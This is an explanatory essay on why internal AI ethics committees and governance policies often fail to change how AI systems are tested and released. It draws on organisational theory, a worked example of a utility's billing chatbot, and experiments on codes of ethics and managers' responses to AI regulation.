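# Why internal AI ethics committees and written governance policies often fail to change how AI systems are tested and released

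## What AI ethics committees and policies do, and where testing and release are decided

An AI ethics committee is a group within an organisation, or tied to it by contract, that examines the AI systems the organisation builds or uses and its rules for them. It may also be called an ethics board, review board or responsible AI council, and "review committee" is a useful general term for a standing internal one. Most committees work alongside a governance policy, which is a written account of how the organisation will assess, approve and monitor its AI systems. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists what a committee might do: advise the directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles and hear from whistleblowers.

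TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?* cites an Ernst & Young analysis that found the number of S&P 500 companies with a committee designated to oversee AI more than tripled in 2025. Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy* reports that a 2025 memorandum directs the larger US government agencies to convene an AI governance board. A recurring complaint is that organisations with these committees and policies still test and release AI systems much as they would have without them. Whether the complaint is fair in a given case depends on who chooses the tests, who sets the standard for passing them and who can hold up a launch.

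### The instruments

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, sort AI governance instruments into structures (ethics boards, AI officers), procedures (impact assessments, audits) and relations (training, dialogue with the people affected). All of them are usually based on a list of principles, such as fairness or transparency. Governments, industry bodies and universities have proposed more than 160 such lists. Principles are too general to settle whether a particular system may launch, so a governance policy turns them into duties. One common duty is to complete an impact assessment, a document in which a product team records whom a system could harm, how badly, and what the team will do about it. Responsible AI staff, whose job is to find and reduce such harms, help teams with this work and often prepare the cases that a committee sees.

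Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one large company's AI governance, from principles to product reviews. Microsoft has just rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019 and sits under the company's AI principles. The company's president and chief technology officer jointly lead a Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings, and "champions" inside the product groups help apply the Standard day to day. A product goes to an additional "Sensitive Uses" review if its use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. Microsoft also has a safety framework, a published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company promises to pause development and deployment if it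 finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

An AI ethics committee is optional. Zapier, a workflow software company, chose not to have one and gave the work to its leadership, IT, legal and talent departments, according to TechTarget.

### The three lines

Many organisations fit these committees and policies into an arrangement that banks and other industries used first, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) calls the Three Lines Model. The first line is the business unit, which supplies the product and manages its risks. The second is the risk function, including compliance staff, which offers expertise and challenges the business unit. The third is internal audit, which independently checks whether the other two are doing their work and reports to the board of directors.

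Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described who would fill these roles in an AI company. Product managers and research leads would own the risks, with an executive such as the chief technology officer ultimately responsible. Risk, legal and compliance teams would support and challenge them. An ethics board could join internal audit in checking both groups if it were independent of management. Most review committees lack that independence, and they usually advise on and challenge particular products, so their role is closer to that of the risk teams.

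Under the Three Lines Model, only management decides whether to release a product. The IIA leaves responsibility for managing risk with the business unit, so by design the people who want the product released also answer for its risks. The IIA also accepts that the risk function is never fully independent of management, and it bars internal audit from making management's decisions. It replaced its statement of the model in July 2026, but the new version keeps the structure and still gives internal audit no decision-making authority, according to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

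Critics of the three lines model, cited by Schuett, point out that business units have often had stronger incentives to make money than to be careful, and that the risk function may not notice that it sees only what the business unit chooses to show it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had put the model in place, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a 2023 paper on auditing AI services, treats whether the three lines work as something for auditors to examine.

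### One chatbot, from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose an electricity supplier wants a chatbot to answer customers' billing questions and offer payment plans. The supplier has a governance policy and a review committee that meets monthly. Its customer-service director has promised the chatbot for the winter.

At the proposal stage, the director decides what the chatbot is for and finds the money. A committee that sees the proposal can still ask whether a chatbot should be doing this work. NIST's *Manage*, part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, recommends formally determining, at this point and again before deployment, whether the system achieves its purpose and whether the work should proceed. The committee might let the chatbot handle billing questions but leave payment plans to human staff. Such a change is easy to make now because nobody has built anything.

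The product team then writes a test plan to run 1,000 past enquiries through the chatbot and compare the answers with the customers' actual bills. That is a sensible test, but a committee might notice that it does not check when the chatbot hands a conversation to a person. If a customer who depends on medical equipment at home writes that they cannot pay, the chatbot should hand over at once. No one will know how often the chatbot does this unless somebody asks for a hand-over test.

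The next step is to set the pass marks, the scores that the chatbot must reach, which the product manager would normally propose. The manager might suggest 95% for the hand-over test when the committee wants 99%. If 2,000 such customers write in over a winter, and the chatbot does as well in use as in testing, the lower mark allows 100 of them to go without a human reply and the higher mark allows 20. The committee could also insist that the team write down the mark before testing begins and settle who may change it afterwards.

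Engineers run the tests, and the chatbot scores 96% on hand-overs. Even this stage involves decisions, though they look clerical, such as which enquiries were too ambiguous to count and what to put in the one-page summary. A committee that reads only the summary is in the position the critics of the three lines describe. It could ask for the transcripts of the failures, or have people outside the product team repeat the test.

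Launch approval is the chatbot's release gate, meaning the chatbot cannot launch until a stated test or approval is complete. The director or an executive above the director signs the approval. A committee with enough authority could refuse the launch, delay it until the hand-overs improve, or limit it to billing questions from a tenth of the customers. Ask Microsoft, Microsoft's web agent for customer questions, is a similar real product. Microsoft released it in stages, kept the ability to pause or reverse changes, and reports that the teams halt deployment if the agent misses its "quality bars". The teams that develop and deploy the agent also evaluate it against those bars, and Microsoft does not give figures for them in its account.

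After the launch, operations staff monitor the chatbot and decide what should trigger an alert. Without the committee's input, they may well track speed, errors and usage. The committee could add a monthly review of conversations in which customers mentioned illness or debt. NIST treats risk management as continuous over a system's life. A single test before launch would soon be out of date for a chatbot whose customers, prices and underlying model all change.

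Withdrawal is again the director's decision, and it is harder by then because the supplier may have cut its call-centre staff. A committee can help by getting a withdrawal rule into writing before the launch. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), sets such a rule for US federal agencies. An agency must have a plan to stop using any "high-impact" AI system that performs below an appropriate level, until it has fixed the system.

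A committee that first hears of the chatbot at launch approval has therefore missed most of the decisions. It can approve or reject the product, but other people have already set its purpose, tests and pass marks.

### Four degrees of authority

What a committee could change at each of these points depends on its standing, and the word "oversight" covers at least four arrangements.

The weakest degree of authority is the right to be informed. The committee receives a list of planned launches or a quarterly report, and nobody has to wait for its reply. Whether a committee has only this right depends more on the procedure than on the committee's rank. For example, Microsoft's responsible AI leaders brief a committee of the company's board of directors to give it "visibility into progress", although a board has the power to do far more.

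An advisory committee gives an opinion that the director may ignore. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues described Microsoft's AETHER committee as advising the company's leadership in this way.

Where the organisation must consult the committee, the director cannot sign until the committee has given its view, but may then overrule it. Unlike advice alone, this requirement forces a pause and leaves a record of who went ahead against a written objection. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review seems closest to this arrangement. It is compulsory for products that meet the criteria, and the company describes the results mainly as guidance and further steps to manage risk. When Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members resigned.

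The strongest power an ethics committee can have is the right to stop a release. BlackLine, an accounting software company, told TechTarget that its AI governance committee has the final say on ethical and risk questions and can delay, modify or halt a deployment. Schuett and colleagues doubt that an internal committee can hold this power securely, because its members are employees, senior management can disband it, and it cannot legally enforce its decisions. An external board can make binding decisions under a contract, but a company that defies them faces at most legal liability for breach of contract. In 2023, the only board with binding powers that Schuett and colleagues knew of was Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of AI models.

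An internal veto lasts only as long as executives respect it. It may still be worth having, since overruling a committee can bring resignations, bad publicity or an open letter from staff. The committee's influence also depends heavily on what happens if it has not replied by the launch date. If the chatbot needs the committee's signature, the launch has to wait, but if the committee has only a right to object, the launch can go ahead.

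### Three different failures

When a harmful system is released despite a policy, people tend to say that governance failed. This can refer to three different events, any of which could happen with the chatbot.

The organisation may not follow its own rule. For example, the policy requires a hand-over test before launch, but the test is running late, so the director launches anyway and promises to complete the test in January. Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap like this between formal rules and daily practice.

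A rule can also fail when the organisation follows it. The team runs the hand-over test on time, the chatbot scores 99%, and the team truthfully ticks every box on the form. But office staff wrote the test messages, in full sentences that contain the words "medical equipment". Real customers write "cant pay n my mums on oxygen", and the chatbot sends them a link to the tariff page.

Finally, the organisation may change the rule so that the planned release complies. The chatbot has scored 96% against a pass mark of 99%. A week before launch, the organisation lowers the pass mark to 95%. The chatbot now passes, and an auditor who compares its score with the current policy finds nothing wrong.

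These failures need different remedies and are detected in different ways. Enforcing the rules more strictly would not help the customer whose mother is on oxygen. Checking whether the team completed the required steps would reveal the missing test, but not the other two failures. The badly designed test can be detected only from what happens to customers, and the lowered mark only from earlier versions of the policy.

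Changing a standard after a test can be justified, since the original standard may have been a guess. When Microsoft's developers examined their image generator MAI-Image-1 for risks to children, they adjusted its filter to block more images and accepted that it would also block some harmless ones. The direction of a change, its stated reason and its timing all matter. Formal exemptions are harder to classify. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the US government's rules for high-impact AI include testing before deployment and written impact assessments, but also a waiver process. An agency with a waiver can skip a safeguard while still following the rules, and only the reasons for the waiver can show whether that was sensible.

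### What would show that a committee made a difference

Evidence that a committee has had an effect must include a change in what the organisation did, such as a test the team had not planned, a higher pass mark, a later or more limited release, or a product that was never released. For the chatbot, the change might be the hand-over test or the decision to leave payment plans to human staff. There must also be some reason to think that the committee caused the change, because a launch that slips from November to January may have been delayed by unfinished code. Minutes, training sessions and completed forms show only that a committee is busy.

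Some companies do report that internal oversight has changed how they test and release AI systems. Zahra Timsah, chief executive of I-Gentic AI, told TechTarget that her company's oversight council had delayed deployments over poor documentation, required extra tests for bias and privacy, and in some cases reduced a system's scope or added human oversight. But I-Gentic AI sells AI governance software, and the account doesn't identify any system or give any dates.

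Larger companies publish more, but they seldom report how many cases their reviewers delayed, narrowed or refused. Microsoft counts more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases concerned AI agents or similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers, but Microsoft does not give a breakdown by outcome. Its case studies describe what happened to individual products, but not whether the review was the cause. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, went through a Sensitive Uses review, opened to a limited programme in March 2026 and reached general release in June. The reviewers may have insisted on the limited start, but software companies also release products in stages for ordinary commercial reasons.

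Cancelled products are the most telling evidence that ethics review affects releases, but they are also the hardest to inspect because there is no product to examine. In 2023 Microsoft said its review programme had led it to decline to build and deploy certain AI applications. Outsiders learned of this claim through the company's own report and press coverage such as Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

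A committee may refuse almost nothing because it has no power, or because product teams expect it to be strict and so fix a risky chatbot beforehand or never propose it. To tell which, an outsider would need dated records of the pass mark as it stood before the test, the committee's objection, and the plan before and after that objection. Companies rarely publish these records, so they tend to come out through regulators, auditors, court cases and former employees, usually after something has gone wrong.

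## Why formal rules and daily practice come apart: the main explanations

Suppose the electricity supplier's records become public and show that it launched its chatbot without the hand-over test that its governance policy required. They would not explain why. The director may never have meant to run the test, the product team may have had nobody who could design one, or the committee may have approved the launch from a summary that left the test out. Organisation theorists have studied such gaps between policy and practice since the 1970s, in settings such as schools, charities and the US space programme. Depending on which of their explanations applies, an investigator would expect to find different evidence, and different remedies would help.

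### Rules that bring legitimacy

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) cited field research showing that staff often broke formal rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. These findings cast doubt on earlier theories, which assumed that companies and public bodies write rules to coordinate complicated work, and that the work then follows the rules. Meyer and Rowan wanted to know why formal rules kept multiplying anyway.

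Meyer and Rowan argue that a society comes to treat certain offices and procedures as the proper way to handle a problem. They call these "myths" because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown that they work. An organisation that adopts them looks modern and responsible, attracts support, and can defend itself against accusations of negligence. But the rules are too general to fit the specific work, so following them closely would often slow it down or make little sense. Checking compliance closely would also be awkward because it would put the mismatch on record. The organisation therefore keeps the rules without making daily work follow them, which is decoupling.

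Managers maintain the gap between formal rules and daily practice by leaving the details to professionals, setting vague goals and avoiding data on results. For example, Meyer and Rowan write, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies help maintain the gap. They tend to accept credentials at face value, because an inspection would imply that somebody was not doing their job.

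A software company whose largest customers ask about AI ethics in their tender documents has a reason to form a review committee even if it hasn't yet decided what the committee will do. If decoupling is the right explanation, we would expect companies in the same industry to have similar committees but very different tests, and to be reluctant to let anyone compare their committees with their testing.

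Meyer and Rowan thought that where buyers can easily judge the product, efficiency decides which organisations survive, and organisations keep their rules and their work closely aligned. A supplier will find out within days if its chatbot quotes the wrong prices, so it will probably test for that whatever the policy requires. But it may never find out how many ill customers gave up on the chatbot and went without help. Practice is most likely to depart from the rules when harms are this hard to detect, and these are the harms ethics committees exist to consider.

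Researchers can measure decoupling if they can observe both what an organisation promised and what it did. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, measured it at large US corporations that adopted share buyback programmes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted proof that companies had their managers under control. Some corporations carried out the programmes, while others left them largely symbolic. The difference could be measured because share purchases leave financial records. An equivalent study of AI would compare the tests a policy promised with the tests engineers ran.

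### Rules that people follow to little effect

A company can follow its written policies and still harm people. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that the usual idea of decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, hides a more common and more consequential form, which they call means-ends decoupling. As demands for accountability grow, organisations come under pressure to do what their policies say, but it often remains unclear whether the required activity achieves its purpose. The chatbot that scored 99% on test messages written by office staff was an example. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to build ever more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals.

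Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that this is likely in "opaque" fields, where observers struggle to see what organisations are doing, trace causes and measure results. Wijen's example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for certified timber or fair-trade coffee. Some studies of these standards report benefits, while others find little effect, no effect or even a negative correlation.

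Wijen mainly argues that fixing one kind of decoupling can worsen the other. People who write standards for an opaque field worry about cheating, so they write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. Such rules work badly in varied and complicated conditions, and they leave the people who follow them less room for judgement. For example, the supplier can easily evade a policy that requires it to "test hand-overs adequately". Requiring a score of 99% on a fixed set of 500 English messages makes compliance easy to check, but a supplier with many Welsh-speaking customers would pass without learning how the chatbot treats them. Wijen thinks rule-makers can reduce the trade-off by encouraging organisations to adopt the goal as their own and by allowing variants for special conditions, but they cannot remove it.

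So where means-ends decoupling occurs, staff will complete the forms and the harm will continue. Stricter enforcement will raise the completion rate but do little for customers. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, a 2024 article on corporate social responsibility, therefore urges researchers to shift their focus from whether companies carry out their programmes to how those programmes affect society and the environment.

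### Satisfying the court and the auditor

Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, uses US law against discrimination at work to describe how the law can protect weak policies instead of strengthening them. The law is ambiguous about what employers must do, so lawyers and personnel managers fill the gap with policies and procedures that suit the way companies already run, and these spread from one employer to the next. Employers cite them when employees sue, and judges gradually come to treat their presence as a sign of compliance, without examining closely enough whether they work. The organisations that the law was supposed to control thus help decide what it means, which Edelman calls "legal endogeneity".

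In a review of the book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies three conditions that favour this kind of symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules. AI governance can easily meet all three. The OMB memorandum, for instance, leaves someone to decide what counts as an appropriate level of performance. Edelman's account differs from Meyer and Rowan's in what it implies about the authorities. It predicts that policies will follow what lawyers expect a judge to accept, and that over time regulators and courts will ask whether a company has a committee, but seldom what the committee has changed.

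Auditors can have a similar effect without any lawsuit. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, which audits often cannot satisfy. Organisations respond by putting their work into a form that auditors can check. Audits also introduce their own values, which can distort the work. Power sees the creation of special units to deal with auditors as an early sign of decoupling, because these units absorb the audit while the rest of the organisation carries on. A summary of Power's later research, published by REF, the UK's university research assessment, adds that before the financial crisis, risks that were easy to audit received more attention than difficult and complex ones.

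For the chatbot, this would mean a file that covers response times and data storage in detail but contains little about customers in distress. The staff who compiled it might have worked hard and honestly. An investigator would find that they focused on whatever was scored, and that their focus shifted when the auditor's checklist changed, even if the risks had not.

### Structural secrecy

In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber seals between the booster segments. Managers overruled them, NASA launched at 36°F, and all seven crew members died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident believing it was a case of misconduct, but she found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it, according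 to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan compares Challenger with the shuttle Columbia, which NASA lost in 2003 after foam struck its wing. Hot gas had eroded the booster seals on flights before the Challenger accident, and foam had repeatedly struck the shuttle before the Columbia accident. Each safe return gave engineers another reason to think they understood the damage, and they came to accept as normal what they had once considered an anomaly. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and tight budgets and schedules reinforced it. NASA stopped flights to repair a cracked fuel duct, which was an obvious danger, but it would not stop them for a thorough study of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

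Before every launch, NASA held a four-tier Flight Readiness Review that was formal, adversarial and open to all. Nobody hid the seal erosion from the reviewers, yet they did not step in. They depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis, and each assessment became the basis for the next as it went up the hierarchy. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, "the way that organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness". NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected too infrequently.

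When specialised teams divide the work, small departures from a standard can add up to a large one without anyone noticing, even if each is on record. Suppose four teams work on the chatbot, and each accepts a change that lowers the hand-over rate by one percentage point, such as shortening the list of trigger words or switching to a cheaper model. Each team sees a fall from 99% to 98% and reasonably considers it tolerable. If the losses add up, the chatbot launches at 95%. No team has lied or skipped a step, and every exception was approved, but nobody was responsible for calculating their combined effect.

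NASA's history also shows that more than one explanation can apply to the same organisation. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left out what mattered most: the office had no direct authority, and local safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw.

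### Who pays for the delay

Economists would start by asking who gains from testing and who pays for it. In an invented example, a further test would delay a launch at a cost of $2 million, and it has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would cost the company $60 million. The test's expected saving is $3 million (5% of $60 million), which leaves the company an expected $1 million better off after paying for the delay.

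Now suppose the product unit makes the decision. Testing would cost it the whole $2 million in sales, but it would bear only a tenth of the loss from a fault, because the rest would fall on other units and the company's central budget. Its expected saving from testing is 5% of $6 million, or $0.3 million. Testing would leave the unit $1.7 million worse off, so it skips the test.

An advisory committee can tell the unit about the 5% chance and the $60 million loss, but if the unit already knows both figures, the advice won't change its choice. Advice can work only by changing what the unit believes or cares about. The unit would find the test worthwhile only if it believed the chance of catching the fault was above one in three, whereas the company as a whole should want the test at any chance above one in thirty. Between those two figures, the unit can accept everything the committee says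 and still be better off launching without the test.

A decision right, meaning the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop a release, changes the outcome because it removes the option of launching without the test. It does not guarantee a good decision. A committee that loses nothing from a delay might demand the same test for a fault with a 1% chance of turning up, spending $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.6 million. Committee members who depend on the unit's director for promotion might make the same choice as the director. The company could instead charge the unit for more of the damage, but in this example the unit would choose to test only if it had to pay more than two-thirds of the loss.

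The company also doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. If $40 million of the $60 million fell on customers who did not sue, the company's expected saving from the test would drop to $1 million, and an executive acting faithfully for the shareholders would skip the test too. In that case, an internal decision right is of little use unless its holder may put customers' losses ahead of the company's. Otherwise the remedy has to come from outside, through liability or regulation.

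Competition between companies makes testing even harder to justify. If the company in the original example has a competitor facing the same choice, and only one of them tests, the other launches earlier and takes $3 million of its sales. Compared with neither testing, each company is $1 million better off if both test. If only one tests, it is $2 million worse off and its competitor is $3 million better off. Each company does better by skipping the test whatever the other does, so both skip it, although both would prefer that both tested. A committee that used its decision right at only one of the companies would cost that company money, giving executives a reason to take the right away.

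If incentives are the main cause, people in the unit will have known about the test and understood its value. Skipped tests will cluster when a delay would hurt the business most, such as before a sales season or just after a competitor's launch. Staff at AI companies often tell interviewers about launch pressure, but reports of pressure alone don't show that incentives are the main cause. Vaughan also found such pressure at NASA, among engineers who sincerely thought the shuttle was safe.

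### Good intentions and too few means

Policies can also fail to change practice because their terms are ambiguous, even when nobody has a conflict of interest or wants to impress outsiders. The supplier's policy might say that the chatbot must offer payment plans "fairly". One committee member takes this to mean that customers in every district should receive offers at the same rate, and another that customers with the same payment history should receive the same offer. If payment histories differ between districts, the chatbot generally cannot do both. The policy does not specify which to test, so the product team picks whichever is easier. Harm can also be hard to measure. A customer on oxygen who received a link to the tariff page may have phoned a neighbour or gone to hospital, and the supplier's data would not show which.

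A more ordinary cause is a shortage of staff. A committee that meets monthly and examines five products at a time can review 60 a year. If the organisation proposes 300, most will be approved on paperwork alone. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) argue that a policy may never be put into practice because the organisation lacks the capacity as well as because it lacks the will. They interviewed the leaders of 200 non-profit organisations around San Francisco, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some leaders used their plans devotedly, while others struggled or failed to put them into practice.

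Late review has a similar effect. A committee that first sees the chatbot when asked to approve its launch may accept design choices it would have changed at the proposal stage, even if everyone involved is still just as committed.

Buying a model from another company limits what an organisation can check, and better staffing would not remove that limit. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) observes that an organisation that buys AI remains accountable for the results, while much of the practical control passes to the vendor. The buyer often cannot inspect the training data or the model's design, and may not be able to see what changed when the vendor updates the model. A buyer could test a chatbot at hand-over in October and have a different model answering its customers by December. It can still test what the chatbot does and negotiate for notice of updates, though a small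 customer may not get it.

Frimpong also makes the bolder claim that more regulation can leave organisations with less control. Frimpong argues that each new requirement adds a committee or compliance function, which splits authority among them until nobody is clearly entitled to intervene. This is plausible, but Frimpong offers it as a hypothesis, without data. It would be hard to test because regulators pay most attention to organisations with complex and risky systems, which would be difficult to control anyway.

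Lack of means is easier to distinguish from bad incentives than from decoupling. If a shortage of people or access is the cause, the records will contain backlogs, late referrals and requests for help, and extra reviewers or a better contract with the vendor should lead to more testing. If a unit gains by skipping the test, it will skip it even when it has enough reviewers.

### The charge of ethics washing

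Critics often accuse companies of ethics washing, which means adopting ethical language or committees to gain trust or avoid regulation, without intending to change practice. A gap between policy and practice cannot prove that intent. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the separation was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Meyer and Rowan likewise insisted that the confidence surrounding a rule separated from practice is "in no way fraudulent".

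Evidence of intent must show what the people in charge knew and wanted at the time. A message from an executive proposing to announce a committee before a parliamentary hearing and keep it out of launch decisions would be strong evidence. So would a statement to a regulator that internal review makes a new law unnecessary, if the person making it knew that the review had never changed a release. If an executive pays for a publicity campaign about the committee but refuses to fund a single full-time analyst for it, that suggests publicity was a higher priority than the committee's work, though perhaps not that there was a settled plan to deceive.

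The timing of a committee's creation is weaker evidence of a company's motives than critics tend to assume. A company that forms a committee a month after a scandal may want to calm the press, or it may have learned something from the scandal. Bromley and colleagues also found that organisations often had several motives for planning at once. At an AI company, the research lead could easily support a committee sincerely while the press office uses it for publicity and the sales director is indifferent to it.

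Even an insincere commitment may have effects that the organisation making it did not want. In 2013, the communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen named statements about responsibility that go beyond what a company does "aspirational talk", and argued that they can stimulate improvement. Meyer and Rowan similarly noticed that people who publicly support a rule also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and that an organisation that promises reform makes its present arrangements look illegitimate. An AI company that publishes a policy for show must hire people to make it credible, and some of them will believe in it. Those people, along with journalists and customers, can then quote the policy back to the company.

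Organisation theorists call it "recoupling" when a rule that staff had treated as ceremony begins to govern their work. Recoupling can cause turmoil, as it did in the American elementary school that Tim Hallett described in 2010, where a new principal enforced accountability rules on teachers who were used to running their own classrooms. Product teams that have long treated an ethics form as a formality might react similarly if a committee started sending forms back.

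The reply is convincing only for some commitments. "We value fairness" binds hardly anyone, while "We will not launch until the chatbot scores 99% on hand-overs" gives critics something to check, provided the company publishes the score and cannot quietly lower the target. Talk can also delay improvement if it satisfies the regulator or customer who would otherwise have insisted on a change. If aspirational talk works, practice should move towards the published rule over several years, and there should be cases where someone invoked the rule and got their way.

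### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could equally well explain why a hand-over test is missing. They differ more in what else an investigator should find, and in what would happen if the review committee gained the power to decide on releases.

| Explanation | What the records should show | If the committee gained a decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Similar committees across an industry, very different tests, and little effort to compare policy with practice | Managers would send it few difficult cases or grant exceptions |
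| Means-ends decoupling | Complete and truthful test forms, with continuing harm | It would enforce the wrong test more strictly |
| Symbolic compliance with law | Policies written to satisfy a court, and authorities that accept them as proof | Little change until courts or regulators asked about results |
| Checking as ritual | Most attention on risks that are easy to score | More paperwork, with the same risks neglected |
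| Structural secrecy | Sincere approvals, many small exceptions, and nobody who added them up | It would approve the same launches from the same summaries |
| Incentives within the company | A unit that understood the test's value and skipped it | More testing at once, if its members did not share the unit's incentives |
| Rivalry between companies | Standards that loosen when a competitor launches | Executives would try to weaken or remove the right |
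| Lack of means | Vague criteria, backlogs, late referrals and unmet requests for staff or vendor access | Longer waits, with little improvement in the tests |
| Ethics washing | Private messages that contradict the committee's public purpose | Executives would resist the change or reverse it when the committee first used the right |

Decoupling and structural secrecy are especially hard to tell apart because both can leave tidy paperwork and senior people who did not grasp the danger. They differ in whether those people were trying to find out. Managers who benefit from decoupling avoid inspection, whereas NASA's reviewers inspected in earnest and still missed the problem. One useful clue is therefore how people responded when somebody offered them the missing information. If an engineer brought the supplier's director a list of all four changes to the chatbot, structural secrecy probably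 explains the earlier silence if the director then postponed the launch, but probably not if the director asked the engineer to keep the list out of writing.

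## What experiments and surveys show about codes and policies

Most explanations of why practice departs from policy assume something about how people respond to rules. Researchers can test part of this in an experiment by giving a rule to some people and not to others, then comparing their decisions. With a survey, they cannot isolate a cause in this way, but they can ask people about the policies of real companies. Both methods have been used to study AI governance, but the experiments involve imaginary decisions, and firms that sell governance services or software published many of the surveys.

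### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code works that way. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer and said what they would do in eleven awkward situations, most of them adapted from posts on a programmers' forum. For each situation, they could choose one of two actions or "unsure".

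About half of the participants, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and they saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that it rested on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the eleven situations, among either students or professionals.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 43% of those with the code and 38% of those without it were willing to write such software. In another situation, a developer could take work data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office, and 84% of professionals in each group chose to stay late.

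The control group also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to that message, not the effect of mentioning ethics at all. The samples were also too small to rule out a modest effect. The widest gap came in a situation about the responsibility to report a problem, where 18% of all participants with the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 32% of those without it. The gap in a situation about collecting users' data was almost as wide. With eleven situations to compare, gaps of this size could arise by chance even if the code had no effect, but they could also reflect a real effect that a larger study would have confirmed.

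Nobody in the experiment had a deadline or a manager to please, which could have biased the result in either direction. People risk nothing by giving the respectable answer to an imaginary question, so a code has less room to improve their answers. But in a real company, a developer might use the code to refuse an instruction, because a manager would find it harder to dismiss a published standard than a personal moral objection. That benefit would not show up in a questionnaire that people answer alone.

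A governance policy can also be far more specific than the ACM code. The electricity supplier's policy required a hand-over test before the chatbot's launch, and someone could check whether the team had run it. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that briefly reading general principles will change what a product team does, but it has little bearing on whether a compulsory test would.

McNamara and colleagues found one difference, unrelated to the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had been willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. The researchers suggest that developers may decide better when they can connect their choice to a case they know. But they had not randomly assigned students to hear about Volkswagen, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Only one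 professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers could not make a useful comparison among professionals.

### Telling managers about the law

For a larger experiment, reported in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States and gave randomly chosen groups a short text about one kind of AI regulation. One text described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made large companies assess their own AI systems. The others covered the agency that regulates the manager's industry, existing law on matters such as negligence and discrimination, or California's privacy act. The control group read that managers would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, but read nothing about regulation, so, as in the study of the ACM code, the comparison group had already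 heard that ethics mattered.

This time the text changed the answers. Managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes, or roughly half a process less per company, given a sample average of about 3.4. They also planned to shift three percentage points of their AI budget to developing strategy, mostly from staff training and buying AI products. On a budget of $1 million, that would be $30,000.

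*How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' Brookings summary of the later journal version, adds that all four texts led managers to rate safety as more important, but none led them to rate job losses as more important. The effects on bias and transparency were less consistent. The researchers suspect that managers respond more readily to harms they can measure. If so, a rule about accidents should change plans more easily than a rule about fairness, which fits the argument that policies fail where their terms are vague.

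The two experiments asked different people about different decisions, and the second had several times as many participants, so it could detect smaller effects. Comparing them therefore cannot show that law works where codes fail. The second experiment also did not find that managers would test AI systems more thoroughly. Planning to use less AI reduces the number of systems that need testing, but it does not improve the testing of those that go ahead.

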